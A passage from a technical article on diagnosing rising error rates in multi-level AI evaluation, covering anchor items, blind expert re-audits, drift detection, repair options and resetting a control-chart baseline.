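Hospitals investigate similar alarms when their death rates look too high. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* describes a monitoring program in Queensland that starts with questions about the data and moves on to the quality of care only where the evidence justifies it. The same order makes sense for audits, since checking records costs less than using experts' time.

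Software faults can look like bad judgment. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of AI judges debate their verdicts. Their program recorded answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate was real. A level-3 judge that changed its output format could set off an alarm in the same way.

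The lab should also look for changes in model, prompt or staff around the time the rate rose. The judge may still be the cause even if the change log is empty. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, tracked an AI job interviewer through five months of human ratings and found that its reliability changed materially between logged updates. A vendor can also change the model behind a fixed version name.

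The charts for lower levels help too, because an inherited fault should be larger at its source. With the rates of the earlier invented stack, each level passes on 86% of any rise in the error rate below it. If level 0 were the only cause of a 9-point rise at level 3, its own error rate would have risen by

$$\frac{9}{0.86^3} \approx 14 \text{ points},$$

which a chart with a reasonable number of audits would show. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, apply this reasoning to teams of AI agents. They fit a model to normal runs, use it to predict the output of each stage, and look for the disturbance whose downstream effects best match the deviations. An error that starts at the second stage can't explain something already odd at the first, and a stage that checks its inputs passes on less of the disturbance.

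Finding the faulty step in a single run is much harder. Two earlier tools cited in the same paper pick the right step in only 21% to 43% of failed runs, depending on the tool and the data. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible a median of two thirds of the run later. Abou Mrad and colleagues, citing Hassoon and Dredze (2026), add that what a judge finds depends on how much of the earlier context it sees. A lab with hundreds of audits has an easier job because it only has to find the level whose rate has changed.

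### Four checks

If the records don't settle the matter, the lab can run four checks.

- **Anchor items.** An anchor item has a fixed expert label and a saved copy of its original inputs. The current level-3 judge judges it again from those inputs.
- **Blind re-audits.** The lab mixes items from the baseline period into the experts' queue, without the old verdicts or any sign that the items are old.
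- **Verified inputs.** Experts check the level-2 verdicts behind a random sample of recent items and correct the false ones. The level-3 judge then judges those items again.
- **Equal difficulty.** The lab compares recent items with baseline items that have the same difficulty rating.

| Cause | Anchor items | Blind re-audits | Verified inputs | Equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse judgment at level 3 | More errors | No change | Disagreements stay high | Rise remains |
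| Worse inputs | No change | No change | Disagreements fall to near baseline | Rise remains |
| Changed auditors | No change | Verdicts shift | Disagreements stay high | Rise remains |
| Harder items | No change | No change | Disagreements stay high | Rise mostly disappears |

A cause that acts alone should therefore show up in one column only.

The verified-input rerun is an experiment, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation between errors at two levels. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests explanations of AI agents' failures in a similar way. It resets the run to just before the suspected step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue without further changes. The score is the share of replays in which the agent completes the task. Using several replays matters because an AI model may do better on a second attempt by luck. For the same reason, the lab should rerun its sample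 with the original inputs and compare the two reruns.

The table can miss a change in the style of the level-2 verdicts, which can cause the level-3 judge to make errors even if every verdict is true. The anchor items don't reveal this fault because their saved inputs are in the old style. Verifying the inputs doesn't reveal it either, since they contain no false verdicts to correct. To catch it, the lab can run the third check again with the inputs rewritten in the old style.

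### A clear result and an ambiguous one

Here are two sets of results that the lab might get. In both, experts disagreed with 34 of the 200 fresh judgments.

| Check | Baseline | Clear case | Ambiguous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items judged wrongly | 14 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 19 of 200 |
| Disagreements when experts re-audit old items | 8 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Disagreements in 100 items, before and after verifying inputs | 8, then 6 | 17, then 15 | 17, then 13 |
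| Disagreements in 200 items that the difficulty mix predicts | 16 | 17 | 20 |

In the clear case, 20 anchor items went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, raising the number wrong from 14 to 30. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least 20 of the 24 would be for the worse only about once in 1,300 tries. The error rate rose by 8 points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.7), so this rise could account for the whole alarm.

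The other checks give no reason to look elsewhere. Experts reversed their old verdict on 9 of the 100 re-audited items, 5 in one direction and 4 in the other, and an auditor error rate of 5% would produce 9.5 reversals on average. Verifying the inputs removed two disagreements, as it did in the baseline period. The fresh audits included 44 messy studies and 156 ordinary ones. At the earlier rates of 24% and 4%, that mix predicts

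$$44 \times 0.24 + 156 \times 0.04 = 16.8$$

disagreements, only about one more than usual. The level-3 judge has got worse.

In the ambiguous case, each check gives weak evidence for the cause it tests. Twelve anchor items got worse and seven got better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that bad 18% of the time. The judge may account for between none and about three quarters of the 9-point rise. The re-audits show a 5-point shift in the experts, with an interval from −2 to 12, so the experts may account for none of the rise or all of it. The inputs may have contributed 2 points, and the 60 messy studies in this sample account for another 2.

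The lab shouldn't treat the largest of these numbers as the cause. Several small changes may have happened together, and the checks are too small to separate them. More re-audits would help most here, because the estimate for the experts has the widest interval. Re-auditing 400 old items instead of 100 would cut the standard error from 3.6 points to 1.8, but at 40 minutes an item it would take 267 hours. The extra re-audits are only worth doing if the result would change the lab's response. Zhang and Esposito prove a simple version of this point, that a finding has no value if the best repair is the same whatever the finding turns out to be.

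### How anchor items identify a changed judge

*Who Drifted*, the source of the earlier comparison of detectors, tests anchor items most fully. When an AI judge's scores for a system fall, either the system has got worse or the judge has become stricter. A team that misidentifies the cause may roll back a system that is working well or ignore a real decline.

The anchors are the items with fixed human ratings from that comparison. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. An e-process tests whether the average gap between the judge's score and the human score has changed from its starting value. The starting value has no sampling error because the original judge scored every anchor.

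The gap depends on the item, its human score and the current judge. The item and its human score never change, so only a change in the judge can change the gap. If only the system has changed, an anchor alarm is a false alarm, and the e-process limits the chance of one to 10%.

A second monitor watches the scores of new answers. If $\tau_{\text{sys}}$ is the position at which that monitor raises an alarm and $\tau_{\text{anc}}$ the position at which the anchors do, the rule has a waiting period of $W$ items, called the guard window:

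- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the system alarm, alone, or at most $W$ items after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the system alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet for the next $W$ items, the verdict is that the system has changed.

When the judge changes, its new scores affect both monitors, which creates a race. The method wrongly blames the system if

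$$\tau_{\text{sys}} + W < \tau_{\text{anc}}.$$

In one run, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchors raised an alarm at item 735 and the system monitor at item 1,098. Because the anchors raised theirs first, the verdict was that the judge had changed, which was correct. The table shows how often the system monitor raised an alarm first in runs where only the judge had changed.

| Change in the judge | Anchors | Guard window | Assistant answers: system blamed | Summaries: system blamed |
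|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulated shift | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Large simulated shift | 50, one every 20 items | 50 | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 10 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 150 | 8 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 300 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

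With too few anchors, the method detected a change but nearly always identified the wrong cause. A more sensitive system monitor also makes this mistake more likely, because it reacts sooner to the distorted scores. On the assistant answers, raising the monitor's sampling rate from 10% to 30% increased the share of wrong verdicts from 7% to 33%. Lengthening the guard window is the easiest fix, since it requires only more time.

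A real model update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, made the judge slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items, the method detected the update in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it detected the update in 4 of 60 runs on each. It never attributed the update to a change in the system, partly because the system monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A chart of disagreements lacks this protection, because a judge that becomes too lenient will disagree with the experts more often.

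The rule also returns "judge" when both the judge and the system have changed, because an audit team can't trust the system alarm until the judge is fixed. The team should likewise repeat the other three checks after repairing a judge.

If the level-3 judge is an AI model, a lab can avoid much of the race by re-judging all its anchors as soon as the chart raises an alarm, as in the invented example. It still needs enough anchors to detect the change. Anchors that show no change also narrow down the cause less in an audit than in *Who Drifted*, where only the system remains as a possible cause. In an audit, the inputs, the experts and the items all remain possible causes.

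### Anchors when the judge is a person with an assistant

In recursive evaluation the judge is often a person working with an AI assistant, and a person can remember anchors they have already judged. Someone who judges 20 items a day, one in five of them an anchor, gets through a set of 200 anchors in ten weeks. After that the anchors repeat, so they partly test memory. If one item in 20 is an anchor, the set lasts 40 weeks, but the lab takes much longer to notice a change. It is safer to divide the anchors among the staff and show nobody the same one twice. Anchors should also look like ordinary work, or people will take extra care over them.

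The lab can run the assistant alone on the same anchors. If its answers have changed, the likely cause is the model or its prompt. If only the final verdicts have changed, the lab should look at the people and at what the display shows them.

Each level needs its own anchors. A level-3 anchor comes with saved inputs, so it can't reveal a change in the judge at level 1. Five levels with 200 anchors each need 1,000 expert labels, and the ones at the top are the hardest to get right. A wrong label does less harm here than in an ordinary audit, because the lab compares the judge with its own earlier performance on the same item. But wrong labels do dull the test. If 15% of them are wrong, independently of the judge's errors, an 8-point rise in the judge's error rate appears as

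$$8 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.15) = 5.6 \text{ points}.$$

Anchors also become outdated. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that fixed cases can't show whether a judge is still reliable on the current mix of cases, and they would pair them with expert review of new ones. A level-3 judge might do as well as ever on last year's studies but fail on a new kind of experiment, so the ordinary audits have to continue. The meaning of a question can also change. If the lab adopts a stricter definition of a "fair comparison", a judge that applies it will disagree with some old labels and seem to have drifted. *Who Drifted* recommends relabeling the anchors from time to time. Running the old and new sets side by side for a while would keep the relabeling from hiding a change in the judge. The lab should also keep anchors out of any data it uses to train judges, since a judge that has learned the answers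 will look reliable even if it isn't.

### When the experts have changed

Zhang and Esposito's job interviewer shows how far a new expert can distort a trend. One reviewer scored every batch of interviews, alone until late May 2026, when a second reviewer joined and took about half of each batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations. With half of the scores coming from that reviewer, the average would fall by about

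$$0.5 \times 0.79 \approx 0.40 \text{ standard deviations}$$

even if the AI hadn't changed. The raw scores flattened out, although the interviewer improved by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August once the researchers adjusted for who had done the scoring.

They could make the adjustment because the two reviewers had batches in common. Within a shared batch, both scored the same AI in the same period, so a gap between their averages reflected a difference in strictness. One reviewer scored every batch, which made it possible to compare scores across periods. This method works only if the lab assigns items to reviewers without regard to difficulty and each reviewer's strictness stays constant. Strictness also varied with the type of failure. An expert may likewise be strict at level 3 and lenient at level 1, so one correction per expert isn't enough.

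The constant-strictness condition is the weak one. If every expert becomes stricter at the same time, the change can show up only when they re-rate old items, not in the overlap between experts. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers rate a set of research ideas and then, typically about three weeks later, a second set that secretly included one idea from the first. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Between the two rounds, the team had tuned an AI system to the researchers' first ratings. The system's ideas seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared after the team adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's rating.

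Individual researchers were very inconsistent. The team calculated that a single person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed. After about a hundred items, a blind re-audit can therefore provide some evidence of whether a group of experts has drifted, but a handful of reversals is not enough to conclude that one expert has.

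### Choosing a response

If the inputs are at fault, the problem lies in the level below, and the lab can repeat the investigation there. If the items have become harder, the judge doesn't need repair, and a risk-adjusted chart would have allowed for the difficulty. But the extra errors still reach level 4, so the lab may want experts to take the hardest items. For the other verdicts, the lab has to choose between options that can do real damage if the verdict is wrong.

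The option that looks most cautious is to stop the recursion at the last certified level. If level 2 is sound, the lab keeps the level-2 verdicts and has experts answer the level-3 questions themselves. Answering 500 questions a month at 40 minutes each takes 333 hours. Suppose the experts are still wrong 5% of the time. A disagreement rate of 17% then means that the judge is wrong on 13.3% of items, so using experts instead cuts the number of wrong verdicts from about 67 a month to 25.

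The same 17% could also arise if the judge is still wrong on only 3.3% of items, as in the baseline period, and the experts' error rate has risen to 14.6%. Handing the verdicts to the experts would then raise the number of wrong ones from about 17 a month to 73. (Both calculations assume independent errors on yes-or-no questions.) So before stopping the recursion, the lab should at least finish the blind re-audits and check what else depended on the judge.

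If someone changed the prompt or the display just before the rate rose, the natural way to repair the assistant is to undo that change, which takes little work and is easy to test. Replacing the model is less certain to help. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of one company's model as judges on four sets of questions, and no release was reliably better than the one before. In another model family, a judge with 32 billion parameters beat one with 1.7 billion by more than 20 points on one set but was a point worse on another. A lab should therefore test a new judge on the lab's own level-3 items before switching.

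Retraining the judge does harm if bad inputs caused the alarm, because the judge may learn to distrust verdicts that will be correct again once someone fixes level 2. If the experts' mistakes caused the alarm, the judge learns those mistakes.

Retraining the auditors or rewriting the rubric is the most dangerous response to get wrong, because it can stop the alarm without fixing the problem. Suppose the judge has got worse, but the lab decides that its experts are too strict and shows them the judge's reasoning as an example to follow. If they come to accept half of the verdicts they used to dispute, the disagreement rate falls from 17% to 8.5%, almost exactly the baseline. The alarm stops, but the judge makes as many mistakes as before. To avoid this, the lab can train the experts on cases with independently established answers, such as rerun studies, and leave the judge's verdicts out of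 the training. A new rubric also changes the question, so the anchors need new labels before the lab reuses them.

In the ambiguous case, the lab could have two experts audit each of the most important level-3 items and settle their disagreements, while leaving the judge and the rubric unchanged until larger checks are complete. This is expensive but easy to reverse, and the double audits show whether the experts have become less reliable.

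### Resetting the baseline

After a repair, the lab needs to restart its chart without treating the bad period as normal. The simplest mistake is to calculate the new baseline from the latest 1,000 audits. If 200 of them come from the faulty period, the baseline becomes

$$\frac{800 \times 8\% + 200 \times 17\%}{1{,}000} = 9.8\%.$$

On a p-chart with batches of 50, it then takes twelve disagreements instead of ten to trigger the alarm. If the fault returned, the chart would have a 13% chance of catching it in one batch, down from 34%.

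The lab should therefore leave out every audit from the start of the fault until the repair. The fault began before the alarm, and the last time the CUSUM score was at zero gives a rough date for it. In the earlier 17-audit example, that was audit 11. The lab should also redo the verdicts that level 3 issued during the faulty period, and any level 4 verdicts that relied on them, but only after the repair. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

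Next, the lab compares the repaired level with the old baseline. The judge's error rate on the anchors should return to about 7%, and fresh audits should show that any remaining rise is tolerable. Suppose experts disagree with 18 of 200 new judgments, or 9%. The rise over the old 8% is 1 point with a standard error of 2.2, so its one-sided 95% upper limit is

$$1 + 1.645 \times 2.2 = 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

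If the lab chose a margin of 5 points in advance, the level passes and can begin a new baseline phase. If the repaired level settles at 12% instead, the lab may still accept that rate, but it should do so explicitly and record the old rate next to the new one, so that the standard doesn't slip over repeated resets.
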